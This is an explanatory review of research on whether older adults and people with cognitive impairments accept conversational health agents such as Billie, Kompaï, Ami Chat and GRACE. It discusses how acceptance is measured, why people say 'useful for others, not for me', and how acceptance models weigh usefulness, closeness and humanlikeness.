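# Acceptance of conversational health agents by older and cognitively impaired people, and the effect of participatory design

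## The people, the agents and what acceptance means

A conversational health agent is a program that people talk or write to in ordinary language and that helps them look after their health or get through the day. One example is Billie, a childlike animated figure shown on a screen next to a calendar of the week. An older woman who has to see the dentist can tell Billie so in her own words. Billie repeats the appointment back ("So, you have a dentist appointment tomorrow at 10"), and she agrees or corrects it. *Virtual Agents as Daily Assistants for Elderly or Cognitively Impaired People* (Yaghoubzadeh, Kramer and colleagues, 2013) introduced an early prototype. *Conversational Assistants for Elderly Users* (Kopp, Brandt and colleagues, 2018) describes a later version that also lets her move or delete the appointment, look it up again, and ask for a reminder.

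The task is medically simple. The researchers, most of them at Bielefeld University in Germany, chose it because a large care provider, the v. Bodelschwingh Foundation Bethel, saw keeping track of the day as an important need among its clients. People who lose track of meals, pills and appointments find it hard to go on living independently, and carers (the paid staff) spend hours reminding them that could go to longer conversations. But an agent helps only people who are willing to talk to it, and many of its intended users have never used anything like it. Researchers usually call this willingness acceptance, though they mean several things by the word.

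### What the agents do and how they work

Reminding people is the simplest job these agents do. *Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents* (Zubatiy, Mathur and colleagues, 2027) describes a smart-speaker program that announced when medication was due and checked during the day whether the person had taken it. The same team's newer agent, Robin, checks in twice a day at times the person has picked, and may mention the weather, activities in the building or something the person wanted to remember.

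*Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (Viranda, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes ARC, a voice agent that coaches people in short spoken sessions on memory, mood, social life and physical activity. ARC borrows methods from human therapists, such as guided talk about a person's past.

Other agents ask questions on a clinician's behalf. Some are screening tools that set memory or word-fluency tasks, and software estimates from the answers whether the person is impaired. Breithaupt, Choi and colleagues (2025) built an agent, described in *Designing and Evaluating a Conversational Agent for Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease*, that instead interviews a patient, along with a spouse or adult child, before a clinic visit. It covers about thirty topics, from memory to changes in personality, and leaves the diagnosis to the neurologist.

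*Conversational Agents for Older Adults' Health* (An, Yi and colleagues, 2025) sorted 72 papers by the agent's main role. Companions (17 papers) and coaches (16) were the most common, and only three papers concerned agents for managing a specific disease. The role matters when interpreting findings about acceptance, because someone who doesn't want an artificial companion may still welcome a pill reminder.

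Most of the older agents are scripted. Developers write the replies in advance, together with the keywords or sentence patterns that trigger them, and the agent gives a stock apology when a remark matches no keyword or pattern. *Conversational Agents in Health Care* (Tudor Car, Dhinagaran and colleagues, 2020) counts ELIZA, a 1966 imitation psychotherapist, as the first conversational agent. It worked from keywords and rules. Unlike ELIZA, the first smart speakers could turn speech into text, but a command still succeeded only if it matched one of a finite set of requests. When a person in the studies by Zubatiy and colleagues mentioned a 49th wedding anniversary and asked for gift ideas, the speaker replied, "I don't know how to help with that".

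An agent built on a large language model (LLM), a model trained on large amounts of text, composes each reply afresh but can still follow quite a strict plan. The interviewing agent of Breithaupt and colleagues works from written instructions that fix the main question for each topic ("Have you noticed any recent problems with your memory?") and the follow-ups for a yes or a no. The model handles the rest, such as rephrasing a question that the patient hasn't understood or steering the talk back once if it wanders. ARC's sessions also have set goals and a set end. "Scripted" therefore refers to an agent's replies, not to the plan of the conversation.

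The difference matters for acceptance because the agents fail in different ways. A scripted agent tends to fail by not understanding the user, who notices and finds it annoying. An LLM agent may understand the question but give a fluent, false answer, which is much harder to notice. The 72 papers that An and colleagues reviewed all appeared before 2024, and LLM agents had reached the public only about a year earlier, so the papers mostly record people's opinions of scripted agents.

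Agents also differ in form. A text chatbot exchanges written messages and a voice assistant speaks and listens, often through a loudspeaker with no screen. An embodied agent appears as a character with a face, gaze or gestures. Boumans and colleagues (2022), in *Voice-Enabled Intelligent Virtual Agents for People With Amnesia*, argue for speech on the ground that people can go on talking for years into a slow cognitive decline, whereas a touchscreen takes digital skills that they may lose. Reading is a hurdle too: some of the people who tried Billie could read little more than isolated words, times and days of the week. On the other hand, a loudspeaker leaves nothing to look at afterwards, which is awkward for a person whose trouble is remembering what someone just said. Billie's design gets round this by showing each appointment on the calendar, and the character can point to it. (Many researchers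 count talking robots as embodied agents as well. They make up 15 of the 72 papers in the review by An and colleagues, so its overall figures are not only about characters on screens.)

Who starts the conversation also matters. Viranda and colleagues distinguish reactive agents, which respond to single requests, from system-initiated ones, which make contact on a schedule or after some trigger. A reactive agent isn't much use to someone who has forgotten there was anything to ask. A system-initiated agent solves that problem but may annoy the user.

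### The groups behind "older" and "cognitively impaired"

Researchers have not agreed on the age at which a participant counts as older. An and colleagues found that the youngest participant was anywhere from 50 to 77 in the studies that gave an age range. Of 78 user studies, 65 had fewer than fifty older participants.

Old age doesn't always bring cognitive impairment. Some slowing of thought is normal with age, but a speaker in a World Health Organization (WHO) interview pointed out that two in three people in their nineties don't have dementia. Mild cognitive impairment (MCI) lies between normal ageing and dementia. A person with MCI has a measurable decline in memory or thinking but still manages daily life largely alone. MCI is the first stage of dementia for some people, but for many others the symptoms stay the same or even improve. The National Institute on Aging's *What Is Mild Cognitive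 Impairment* (2021) estimates that 10 to 20 per cent of people aged 65 or over with MCI develop dementia within a year.

WHO's *Dementia* (2026) defines dementia as a condition that affects memory, thinking and the ability to carry out daily activities, and that gets worse over time. Various diseases cause it, most often Alzheimer's disease. Early signs include forgetting recent events, losing track of time, and struggling to follow a conversation or find a word, all of which directly affect talking to a machine.

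Intellectual disability begins early in life and is not a decline. *Defining Criteria for Intellectual Disability*, from the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities (AAIDD), requires significant limitations in both intellectual functioning (learning, reasoning, problem solving) and everyday skills, beginning before the age of 22. AAIDD tells assessors to assume that a person's functioning will improve with suitable support over a sustained period.

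Acquired brain injury is brain damage that occurs after birth and is neither hereditary nor degenerative. The Brain Injury Association of America's *Brain Injury Overview* lists falls, strokes, tumours and lack of oxygen among the causes. The effects depend on the cause, the part of the brain affected and the severity, according to the Brain Foundation's *What is an acquired brain injury*, so one person may lose fluent speech while another may speak normally but remember very little.

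Researchers use "cognitively impaired" for varying combinations of these groups. Breithaupt and colleagues use it for MCI and dementia. In the 2013 Billie study, the eleven impaired participants who talked to the agent were adults aged 24 to 57 with mild to moderate intellectual disability. The six older participants, aged 76 to 85, had no clinically relevant impairment, and nobody in either group had a reported diagnosis of dementia. Kopp and colleagues later wrote that older and disabled users share "mild cognitive impairments". For an adult with a lifelong disability, that phrase can't mean the diagnosis of MCI, although it looks like it.

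A result from one group might still hold for another. Yaghoubzadeh and colleagues note that older people with cognitive symptoms and people with congenital or acquired impairments can both have reduced working memory and trouble concentrating, and they take this as a reason to try similar designs for both. That seems a good reason to try a design, but not to assume both groups will accept it equally, because acceptance depends on more than working memory. A man of thirty with an intellectual disability who learns to use Billie this month will probably still know how next year, and may well be better at it. A woman with dementia may not remember tomorrow that the figure on the screen is there to help her, and her understanding of it will probably decline. She can also compare herself with her earlier, more capable self, so a reminder that feels to him like a bit more independence can feel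 to her like evidence of loss. Experience with computers also matters, and the disabled participants in the Billie study were used to them and came from an institution that ran computer and photography courses.

A favourable result from adults with intellectual disability is not evidence that people with dementia will accept the same agent. The same caution applies even between more similar groups. Viranda and colleagues drew on research into mild cognitive impairment (MCI) when they designed ARC, but they tested it with older adults in general and state that their findings don't extend to people with MCI.

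### Four measures of acceptance

Researchers who report that people "accepted" an agent may have measured any of the following.

| Measure | What it records | Usual way of getting it |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | Whether the person thinks well of the agent | Ratings or remarks, before or after a trial |
| Intention | Whether the person wants or expects to use it | A direct question about future use |
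| Use | Whether, and how often, the person talks to it | Logs, recordings, observation |
| Continued use | Whether the person keeps going once the novelty has worn off | Logs over weeks or months |

In the Billie study, for instance, the researchers measured attitude by asking "Do you think Billie could be of help to you?" Participants gave a rating from 1 (best) to 6 (worst), and those who might find numbers difficult could point to a chart of faces. Formal models predict intention from beliefs like this, but intending to use an agent is different from actually talking to it at home.

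In an invented case, Ruth, who is 81 and has MCI, tells an interviewer that a talking reminder is a splendid idea but that she wouldn't want one herself. Her daughter installs one anyway. The device logs thirty exchanges a day in the first week, but after a month it is in a drawer. Ruth scores high on attitude, low on intention, high on initial use and low on continued use, so whether a study finds that she accepted the device depends on which of these it measures.

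The thirty exchanges may also be misleading, because most of them might be Ruth repeating a request that the speaker failed to recognise. Zubatiy and colleagues warn that their logs counted every failed attempt as an interaction, so frustration could be mistaken for enthusiasm. Logs can also undercount successful use when an agent speaks first. If Robin mentions the afternoon's concert and the listener goes without answering, the log shows no reply, even though the check-in served its purpose. While the team was setting Robin up, one participant asked whether there was anything to do or whether it would "just work".

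It may also be unclear whose use a log records. When a person with MCI lives with a care partner (a relative or friend who helps), the care partner may set the reminders and give most of the commands. "Continued" use also has no fixed length. A home trial of Billie ran for about 15 days, while Zubatiy and colleagues left smart speakers in homes for ten weeks.

### How researchers study acceptance

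In an interview, a researcher questions one person, from a fixed list or more freely. In a focus group, several people discuss a subject together, so one person's remark can prompt or silence another's. Yaghoubzadeh and colleagues found focus groups unworkable with their disabled participants because of how these participants behaved in groups, so the researchers interviewed them individually and held the focus groups with their carers. The focus group findings are therefore the carers' views, and carers may want something different from an agent than the people they look after.

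In a Wizard-of-Oz study, the participant talks to what seems to be a working agent while a hidden person, the wizard, chooses its replies. Billie's wizard had about a hundred prepared responses and could type others. This method lets a team test a conversation before the software can handle it. It also bypasses speech recognition, so the participant judges an agent that recognizes speech about as well as a person does. Boumans and colleagues excluded such studies from their review.

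Participatory design, or co-design, lets future users help decide what a team builds, though how much say they get varies widely. The Billie team planned it in steps: a group discussion of a fictional person's needs, a live demonstration, a Wizard-of-Oz session followed by an interview, and a final group discussion to guide further work. A participant who completes these steps has influenced the design a little, but has also learned what the agent is, tried it, and got to know its developers. Any of these could change their opinion of the agent, so it is hard to treat participatory design as a neutral way of collecting opinions.

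## What people say before they have used an agent

Early in the Billie project, the Bielefeld researchers interviewed ten older people, seven women and three men aged 76 to 85. They asked what help the interviewees needed, what they thought of modern technology, and how they spent their days, to see where an assistant might fit in. Yaghoubzadeh and colleagues report that the interviewees mainly mentioned physical problems as the reason they needed help. Several were reluctant to hand over any task to anyone. The interviewees could rarely say what they would want from an assistant, because they had no clear picture of what the technology could do.

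The researchers suggest that older people barely notice a gradual loss of mental ability, or deny it, when they talk about themselves. They are right to qualify this with "arguably", because the paper mentions no memory test for the ten interviewees. An interviewee who complained about her knees and not her memory may have had a good memory. The researchers' explanation for the reluctance to delegate is even vaguer ("possibly due to biographical issues"), and they give no example.

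Next came a focus group of six people aged 73 to 85, whose experience ranged from not owning a mobile phone to making video calls. When they discussed a fictional older person, they suggested reminders to eat and drink, to see the doctor and to remember birthdays. But only two of the six thought a virtual agent would help them personally. (Four did after they had tried Billie.)

Yaghoubzadeh and colleagues conclude that the older participants at first saw the system as useful mostly "for third persons". This conclusion describes the discussion and is not a measurement. They report which reminders participants thought the fictional person needed, but not how many of the six thought that person should have an agent. Someone can agree that a neighbour needs reminding about the dentist and still think a paper calendar would be enough.

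### The same answer about robots

Much of the other evidence on this point concerns robots, not chatbots. Wu, Wrobel and colleagues (2014), in *Acceptance of an assistive robot in older adults*, invited eleven people aged 76 to 85 to a "Living Lab", a test site at a Paris hospital. Six had MCI and five had no impairment. They used a robot called Kompaï for about an hour a week over four weeks. Kompaï is a wheeled robot with a touchscreen that keeps a calendar, gives medication reminders, makes video calls and responds to simple spoken phrases, so its functions are quite close to Billie's.

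All eleven said they didn't intend to use such a robot at the moment, because they were still independent. When the researchers asked whether they might one day, four said they would if they lost their independence and two called it a last resort. Three ruled it out for good, one thought she was too old to learn, and one couldn't say. Participants still considered the robot useful for people who were disabled or alone. A 76-year-old with MCI said that "if I were handicapped, maybe it would interest me". The interviews followed the first and last sessions, so participants had already seen the robot.

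*Are we ready for robots that care for us?* (Pino, Boulay and colleagues, 2015) compared people with MCI, care partners of people with dementia, and healthy older people. The 25 participants watched a demonstration of a similar robot and discussed it in small groups, but didn't operate it. They then rated its usefulness and their own willingness to use it, from 0 to 3.

| Group | Usefulness | Would use it now | Would use it in future |
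|---|---|---|---|
| People with MCI (10) | 1.9 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Care partners (7) | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Healthy older people (8) | 1.1 | 0.1 | 2.1 |

Across the whole sample, willingness rose from 0.84 for the present to 1.96 for the future, a statistically significant difference. People who say "later" therefore seem to mean much the same as people who say "for others", namely that the robot suits someone older and frailer, whether a stranger or themselves in ten years.

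The differences between the groups are less certain. Pino and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups on any of the three ratings, although with seven to ten people in each group, their tests could easily have missed a real difference. They still take the higher scores among people with MCI and care partners as confirmation that current need drives acceptance. The two Paris studies also share a hospital and a senior researcher, so they aren't fully independent.

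Some objections to robots don't apply to chatbots. One person with MCI might have been interested in a smaller robot, and a chatbot on a phone takes up no extra room. Visitors are also less likely to notice it. Objections to needing help probably still apply, because a chatbot that reminds people to take their pills suggests the same need as a robot that does.

### How "useful for others, not for me" can arise

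Ruth, the invented 81-year-old who praised a talking reminder but didn't want one herself, could have reached that view in several steps. The studies support some of these steps much better than others.

People who have never seen an agent probably begin by working out who it is for. They have to rely on the description, and researchers tend to describe a forgetful person who lives alone. For example, the fictional user in the study by Pino and colleagues, Mr A, was 81, lived alone and had memory complaints. There is direct evidence that people think about the intended user. All of the participants in the study by Wu and colleagues associated the robot with negative sides of ageing, such as loneliness and dependence. The healthy group in the other Paris study thought of frail, isolated or disabled people, including younger people with multiple sclerosis.

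Ruth would then compare this imagined user with herself. One healthy participant told Pino and colleagues that the robot was not useful "because I am too young", although the youngest person in that group was 69. Another said they were "still active". The transcripts show that people reason this way, but they aren't necessarily deceiving themselves, because a healthy person who says she doesn't need a memory aid is right.

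So far Ruth has only decided that she doesn't need the device, but fear of stigma would give her a reason to avoid it even if she did. In their review, An and colleagues compare conversational agents with walkers and hearing aids, which can draw attention to what a person can no longer do. An 83-year-old in the Living Lab said of her circle, "we do everything to distance ourselves from the image of dependence". In Pino and colleagues' study, only people with MCI raised concerns about stigma. One feared that others would think people get a robot because "they are not worth a human company".

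These remarks show that the fear exists, but not how much refusal it causes. Pino and colleagues offer two theories. One is that people avoid products associated with a group if they don't want to be mistaken for its members. The other is that people look down on old people to distance themselves from their own ageing. Both theories fit the quotations, but they are interpretations, because neither Paris team measured how much each participant feared being misjudged and then checked whether the more fearful ones refused more often.

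Denial is harder still to establish. Suppose Ruth, who has MCI, tells an interviewer that her memory is fine. She may be refusing to admit the problem to herself, or she may be unaware of it, as some people with cognitive impairment are. She may also know about it and see no reason to tell a stranger. To separate these cases, a researcher would need at least a memory test and an account from someone who knows her, and even those wouldn't show whether she was in denial or just keeping the problem private. The interviews do show people avoiding the thought of the future, which is slightly different from denial. When an interviewer in the Living Lab asked a 77-year-old with MCI about using a robot later on, the person replied, "I refuse to think about it. It's dependence."

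Fear of losing control may explain why some Bielefeld interviewees didn't want to delegate anything. In Paris, too, a participant with MCI expected the robot to restrict their autonomy, and members of a focus group that Wu and colleagues held after the trial wondered whether people would lose the ability to do things that a robot did for them. On the other hand, a healthy 79-year-old liked the idea of a robot because she disliked having "someone who tells me to do this and that" in her home. She saw the robot as a less bossy alternative to a human helper, so whether an agent threatens someone's control depends partly on what it replaces.

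The last possible reason is that people can't picture the product, but in the Living Lab, seeing one was evidently not enough to increase acceptance. After four weekly sessions, participants answered the acceptance questionnaire much as they had after the first. The healthy group's attitudes even became less favourable, though not significantly. Participants spent only about four hours in the laboratory, and the voice control often failed, so a month at home with a working device might have produced a different result.

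A much less psychological explanation is that people looked at the product and judged it not worth having. Five of the eleven people in the Living Lab questioned what the robot added to devices they already knew. "If we have a computer, we don't need it", said a healthy 76-year-old. In *Circumspect Users*, Barros Pena, Clarke and colleagues (2021) object to treating older people as merely sceptical of digital technology, and argue that older people bring informed criticism of its role in society. A research team that reads every refusal as denial or fear will have trouble recognising when people find its product no better than a computer.

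The explanations lead to different remedies. If the problem is stigma, it makes sense to design for "someone who is capable" and not for "someone who needs help", as An and colleagues propose. Wu and colleagues similarly favour products for everybody, so that owning one doesn't reveal anything about the owner's health. But if the person has no use for the product, a more flattering design won't make it useful.

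### People with a diagnosis

Healthy people may turn down a memory aid because they don't need one, so people with a diagnosis provide a better test. In the Living Lab, the six participants with MCI rated the robot about as low as the five healthy participants did. The participants with MCI in the study by Pino and colleagues were more open. They ranked help with cognitive problems first among the robot's possible functions, which suggests they weren't denying those problems, but their willingness to use it now (1.1) was below the middle of the scale.

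The care partners' future scores suggest a risk in waiting. A person with mild symptoms may no longer be able to learn to use a robot by the time the need is obvious, even if "not yet" seems a sensible answer now. Several care partners doubted that their relative could learn to use one at all. One woman said that her husband now struggled with the telephone, which he had used for over seventy years.

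In *Challenges for Service Robots*, Korchut, Szklener and colleagues (2017) report a much warmer response from a survey of 83 patients (67 with MCI and 16 with early Alzheimer's disease), 81 care partners and 100 medical staff in Poland and Spain. Over 80 per cent of respondents thought replacing a human caregiver with a robotic assistant was a good idea, and over 60 per cent of the patients wanted to treat the robot as a friend.

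This is hard to reconcile with the eleven refusals in Paris. The samples and countries differ, and 81 per cent of the patients in the survey already had a positive attitude to technology. The questions also differed, since people can approve of robotic assistants in general without agreeing to have one at home soon.

In the survey, patients also saw their needs differently from how other people saw them. The figures below are the percentages of each group that rated a function as highly necessary.

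| Function | Patients | Care partners | Medical staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminding the patient to take medication | 51 | 74 | 89 |
| Reminding the patient to eat or drink | 25 | 54 | 67 |
| Reminding the patient of birthdays and medical appointments | 42 | 42 | 61 |

Patients may underestimate how often they forget, or the others may overestimate it. Staff in a memory clinic see people who are having trouble, and a care partner who worries about missed pills has a reason to want a reminder whether or not the patient does. In *Digital Assistive Technology Acceptance and Use by Caregivers of Older Adults*, a relative who had set up a voice assistant for medication was pleased that "I don't have to watch over Grandpa all the time". That is a real benefit, but it is the relative's. Patients and care partners agreed about birthdays and appointments, which people of any age forget, so perhaps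 patients find those reminders easier to admit to needing. The survey can't settle this. (Its questions also grew out of focus groups with staff and care partners, in which no patients took part.)

For *Designing Mindfulness Conversational Agents for People With Early-Stage Dementia and Their Caregivers* (2022), Seah, Zhang and colleagues interviewed five people with early-stage dementia and five care partners about a conversational agent that would guide the two of them through exercises such as mindful breathing. Four of the people with dementia and three of the care partners already used Alexa, Siri or Google Assistant for reminders, music or conversation. When the researchers asked them to imagine doing the exercises with an agent or over a video call, three people in each group preferred the agent because it would be available at any time, even at night. The others thought a video call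 would be more personal.

None of the interviewees gave the "not for me" answer. They showed no sign of denial either, as all five people with dementia named the loss of their abilities as one of their main challenges. The "not for me" answer may be missing because a mindfulness exercise doesn't mark anyone as impaired, or because the agent would serve both partners. The question also asked people to compare two formats, so a person could prefer the agent without wanting either. The selection of participants may also have contributed. They answered advertisements in dementia groups on Facebook and gave their interviews over Microsoft Teams, and the researchers excluded two volunteers with dementia who had trouble with the questions or the software. Seah and colleagues call the remaining interviewees tech-savvy and possibly unrepresentative.

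### What interviews can and cannot show

Interviews are good for finding out people's reasons. A questionnaire could have recorded that an 83-year-old had no intention of using Kompaï, but not that her friends try to avoid the image of dependence. Interviews are much less useful for estimating how common a reason is or predicting what people will later do.

Politeness pushes answers towards approval, because participants usually know that the person asking has some stake in the product, and praise is easy to give. A refusal is therefore generally better evidence than a compliment. All eleven people in the Living Lab called the experience interesting, nice or fascinating, but none of them wanted the robot. "Maybe one day" is harder to interpret, because it may be a forecast or a polite no. Some of the high scores for future use in the study by Pino and colleagues could also reflect politeness.

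Hypothetical questions are also hard to answer. When healthy people are asked whether they would use a robot one day, they have to predict what they will want after a decline that may never happen. One participant in the Living Lab declined to guess and said she would have to reflect on it.

Recruitment also affects the results, because people who dislike technology seldom volunteer for a study of it. The Living Lab participants came from a list of people who had already agreed to take part in research, and nine of the eleven had a college degree. Even they turned the robot down, so the general population may well have been less keen. The same bias makes favourable results harder to interpret, because the mindfulness interviewees may have joined the study because they were already enthusiastic.

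### People who already use LLM chatbots

Most of these studies predate public LLM chatbots, and their participants had to imagine a machine that could hold a conversation. *Empowerment or disempowerment?* describes a newer generation of older people, with more education and digital experience, who already ask generative AI about diet, sleep and exercise at home.

For *Dialoguing with algorithms*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2026) interviewed sixteen people aged 64 to 78 in a city in eastern China, all with at least two chronic illnesses. The participants talked about chatbots as something for their own use. A woman of 70 with high blood pressure, diabetes and gout asked one whether she could combine the drugs from her three doctors. Others used a chatbot to prepare questions for an appointment, or to decide at night whether a symptom could wait. They generally saw chatbots as a supplement to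 their doctors rather than a replacement.

Self-image still mattered to these people, but it sometimes made a chatbot more appealing. A man of 73 had failed three times to use one and thought himself too stupid, until his granddaughter patiently taught him. "I feel I'm not senile yet", he said. He saw managing a chatbot as evidence against decline, whereas the Paris participants felt that a robot suggested it. Another man felt useless because his son always took the phone and did the searching for him.

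A likely reason for the change is that students and office workers use general chatbots too, so using one doesn't identify anybody as frail. Wu and colleagues hoped that products designed for everyone would have this effect. Generation may matter too. Eight of the eleven people in the Living Lab said that their generation didn't take easily to technology, and some expected later generations to be less reluctant. Going by their ages, the oldest person Lin and colleagues interviewed was born about ten years after the youngest of those eleven.

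Neither explanation is secure, however, because Lin and colleagues only recruited people who had asked a chatbot about their health in the past month, and who were therefore likely to see a use for one. The study can show that the old pattern has exceptions, but not how many older people know about chatbots and don't want to use them. *We need to avail ourselves of GenAI to enhance knowledge distribution* (2025) reports more mixed responses from older people who had just tried a tool for learning about generative AI. Three said that they understood generative AI better and were more willing to use it, while three others reported no change, in one case because the person already used it often. Some still hesitated, but over privacy rather than self-image. One said "You have no guarantee" about what happens to information after it goes into a computer.

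People with cognitive impairment still object to being treated as impaired when health tools use LLMs. In *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 45 people who had used health tools with generative AI built in, and interviewed 31 of them directly. Many of the tools had protective features, such as limits on chatting time or a requirement to consult the family. Almost everyone with mild impairment found some of these features restrictive or tiring. One man of 60 couldn't change the time of a reminder without a second person's face recognition. "I want to be like a normal person", he said, and described the constant care as suffocating. Another man, aged 67, objected to needing approval for decisions he could make himself: "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity."

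These men wanted the ordinary version of the AI, without the features that marked them as patients. In the robot studies, people with similar feelings tended to reject the whole device, perhaps because nobody offered them a version meant for everyone.

People with more severe impairment complained less. A 69-year-old man with moderate impairment said that the restrictions would once have made him quite angry, but now that his mind was slower, "this kind of limited information is just right for me". For everyone with severe impairment, the researchers had to rely on relatives and doctors, one of whom said of a patient, "She just does whatever she's told." Meng and colleagues warn against mistaking such compliance for satisfaction. The patient may have got used to the system, her helpers may have dealt with the annoying parts for her, or she may no longer have been able to object.

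## How an agent's usefulness, manner and appearance affect willingness to use it

Researchers use acceptance models to weigh the reasons people give in interviews for wanting or refusing an agent. An acceptance model is a list of beliefs and circumstances that might lead someone to adopt a technology, together with a statistical method for testing how well the list predicts who wants it.

### How acceptance models work

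Many of these models build on the technology acceptance model, which has two main predictors. Perceived usefulness is how much a person expects the technology to help with some goal, and perceived ease of use is how effortless it seems. The goal depends on the product. Rüth and Eifler (2026) explain in *Why should I use social chatbots?* that a companion chatbot is useful if it entertains people or satisfies a wish for social contact. A high usefulness score for a companion chatbot therefore doesn't show that people would want to use it as a pill reminder.

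The senior technology acceptance model adds factors that change with age. *Comprehensive Senior Technology Acceptance Model of Daily Living Assistive Technology* defines these factors, which include confidence in one's ability to use the technology, anxiety about using it, and the belief that support is available. They also include health, physical functioning, cognitive ability, social relationships and satisfaction with life.

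Researchers test such a model by asking people how much they agree with a series of statements and combining the answers on each factor into a score. They then calculate which scores together best predict another, usually intention to use.

The model's success is reported as "variance explained". Suppose four people rate their intention to use a chatbot at 2, 4, 4 and 6 out of 7. Guessing the average, 4, for all of them would be wrong by 2, 0, 0 and 2. Squaring these errors, so that big misses count for more, and adding them up gives 8. Now suppose that the person who answered 2 and one of those who answered 4 lack confidence with technology, while the other two have plenty. Guessing 3 for the first pair and 5 for the second leaves four errors of 1, whose squares add up to 4. The total has halved, so confidence explains 50 per cent of the variance. Confidence doesn't necessarily cause the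 intention to use a chatbot, since people may feel confident about chatbots because they already like them.

In its first test, *Gerontechnology acceptance by elderly Hong Kong Chinese*, the senior model explained 68 per cent of the variance in questionnaire respondents' self-reported use of gerontechnology (technology for older people). The respondents were 1,012 people aged 55 and over. *Predictors of gerontechnology acceptance by older Hong Kong Chinese*, apparently based on the same survey, reports that usefulness, ease of use and attitude, the core of the older models, had no significant effect on use. This is plausible because people may use technology they don't want. Ruth, the invented 81-year-old, didn't want a talking reminder but used one at first because her daughter had installed it.

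*Understanding older adults' acceptance of Chatbots in healthcare delivery* (Yu and Chen, 2024) found a similar gap between intention and use among 428 Chinese people aged 60 and over. Intention depended on the benefit and effort people expected and on what others around them thought. Use depended on the support available, physical condition and a need for self-actualization, roughly the wish to fulfil one's potential. So a design change that raises intention may not increase use much if nobody is there to help when the chatbot stops working.

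Ease of use also seems to be insufficient by itself. Welch (2023), in *Older adults' experience with virtual conversational agents for health data collection*, had 260 people aged 60 and over answer health questions put by a chatbot. They gave it 5.8 out of 7 for ease and found it mentally undemanding, but only 4.7 for usefulness. Their willingness to recommend it came out at zero on a scale that subtracts the share of critics from the share of enthusiasts. People who answered 21 questions thought the chatbot more useful than people who answered 66, which suggests that some of the low score was about the form and not the agent. (Welch works for Doxy.me, a company, and the study was meant to guide the development of a chatbot of this kind.)

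### Closeness and humanlikeness in a companion chatbot

Researchers at the Singapore University of Technology and Design applied the senior model to Ami Chat, an LLM companion they had built for older Singaporeans. People talk to it instead of typing, and its avatar, a cartoon of a warm-hearted Singaporean woman, replies in short, colloquial phrases. According to Asia Research News' *Chatbot companions win over older adults by being genuine rather than ‘human’*, 140 people aged 60 to 89 tried Ami Chat in a single session and then answered questions about whether they would use a social chatbot in daily life. The study was published in *Innovation in Aging*.

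The study added three social measures to the standard factors. Anthropomorphism is how humanlike the chatbot seems, authenticity is how genuine and responsive it feels, and closeness, or "social interaction intensity", is how much the exchange resembles a conversation with a friend.

The standard factors explained 26 per cent of the variation in people's intention to use the chatbot, and the social measures a further 27 per cent. The total of 53 per cent is good for a questionnaire but too little to identify which individuals will want a chatbot. Prediction errors would typically still be about 69 per cent as large as if everyone were assumed to have the average intention. Participants were keenest when they felt confident and supported in using the chatbot, when it seemed authentic, and when the conversation felt close.

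The social measures may also have been linked to intention to use the agent partly because the same people answered all the questions just after a single conversation. Someone who enjoyed the chat might give high ratings for genuineness, closeness and intention, even if the first two did not lead to the third.

By contrast, among participants who found the conversation equally close, those who thought Ami Chat more humanlike were less willing to use it. The condition "equally close" matters a lot, and figures from an earlier, smaller study show why. In *Older Adults’ Attitude Towards and Intent to Use of AI-Powered Conversational Agents*, Sou, Lau and colleagues (2025) had 32 people aged 66 to 85 talk to Ami Chat for around 20 minutes. Each additional unit of closeness went with 1.30 more units of intention to use it, and each additional unit of humanlikeness went with 0.65 fewer.

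If a chatbot that seems one unit more humanlike also makes the conversation feel half a unit closer, the added closeness raises intention by half of 1.30, or 0.65, which exactly cancels the loss from humanlikeness. A researcher who ignored closeness would then find no link between humanlikeness and intention. If the extra humanlikeness brought a full unit of closeness, the same researcher would conclude that older people liked humanlike chatbots. These figures are uncertain because they come from only 32 participants, but the coefficient for humanlikeness was also negative in the study of 140.

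Asian Scientist's *Older Adults Prefer AI Companions That Don’t Pretend To Be Human* (2026) omits the condition about closeness, and its headline goes further than the evidence. All participants interacted with the same cartoon woman, so they could not compare her with a less humanlike version. The finding concerns those who happened to see her as more humanlike. Yow Wei Quin, who led the research, suggests that people may not want "chatbots that pretend to be people". That could be right, but the participants who found Ami Chat very humanlike may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as already finding talking machines eerie.

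In Singapore, participants who rated their health less positively were more willing to use Ami Chat, although the senior model assumes that people in better health will find technology easier and more useful. The pattern came mainly from difficulty concentrating and lower satisfaction with life. This makes sense for a companion, which people might want more when life is going badly. It is at most weak evidence about people with cognitive impairment, because trouble concentrating has many causes. The team describes the results as first impressions, and the intention to use it that participants reported as a stand-in for lasting use.

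### A short trial of GRACE

GRACE is a bright yellow, 3D-printed robot with an animated face on a screen, designed to lead people with early dementia through mental exercises. In *A Hybrid Rule- and Large Language Model–Based Embodied Voice Assistant (GRACE)*, Vinay, Uetova and colleagues (2025) tested it with 21 German-speaking people aged 60 and over (average age 69). They excluded anyone with a cognitive or hearing impairment.

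Each session lasted 10 to 15 minutes and mixed scripted parts with LLM parts. GRACE first asked about topics such as hobbies and home towns, and the LLM composed a supportive remark or a fun fact in reply. Participants then played a game with fixed rules in which they guessed animals from their sounds. Next, they chose whether to do a recorded breathing exercise or a memory exercise first. In the memory exercise, GRACE read out a short shopping list, the participant repeated it, and the LLM helped work out which items were right.

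| Statement | Average agreement (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| GRACE's response was easy to understand | 6.19 |
| Using GRACE was fun | 5.95 |
| Working on the exercises with GRACE was useful | 5.76 |
| GRACE motivated me to do the exercises | 5.48 |
| I could control the interaction | 5.19 |
| I would continue interacting with GRACE | 5.14 |

All six averages are significantly above the neutral 4, but that is a fairly easy test for people who had volunteered to meet a robot. Vinay and colleagues treat the 6.19 as a score for ease of use, but the statement is about understanding GRACE's speech, and a researcher started every session. Willingness to continue had the lowest average, 5.14. Before the session, participants had given an average of 5.38 to the idea of using a voice assistant for activities that improve their quality of life. The two questions differ, so the lower score doesn't show that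 willingness fell, but there is no sign that meeting GRACE made anybody keener.

In interviews afterwards, participants praised GRACE as clear, friendly and attentive, and several enjoyed the exercises. They also complained that it reacted slowly and sometimes misunderstood them. It was probably slow because it sends speech to an online service for transcription, may send the text to an LLM for a reply, and needs another service to turn the reply into speech. The software stores speech it has already generated, so scripted lines can skip some of these steps. The delay is probably worst in the LLM parts, which are meant to make the conversation feel more natural.

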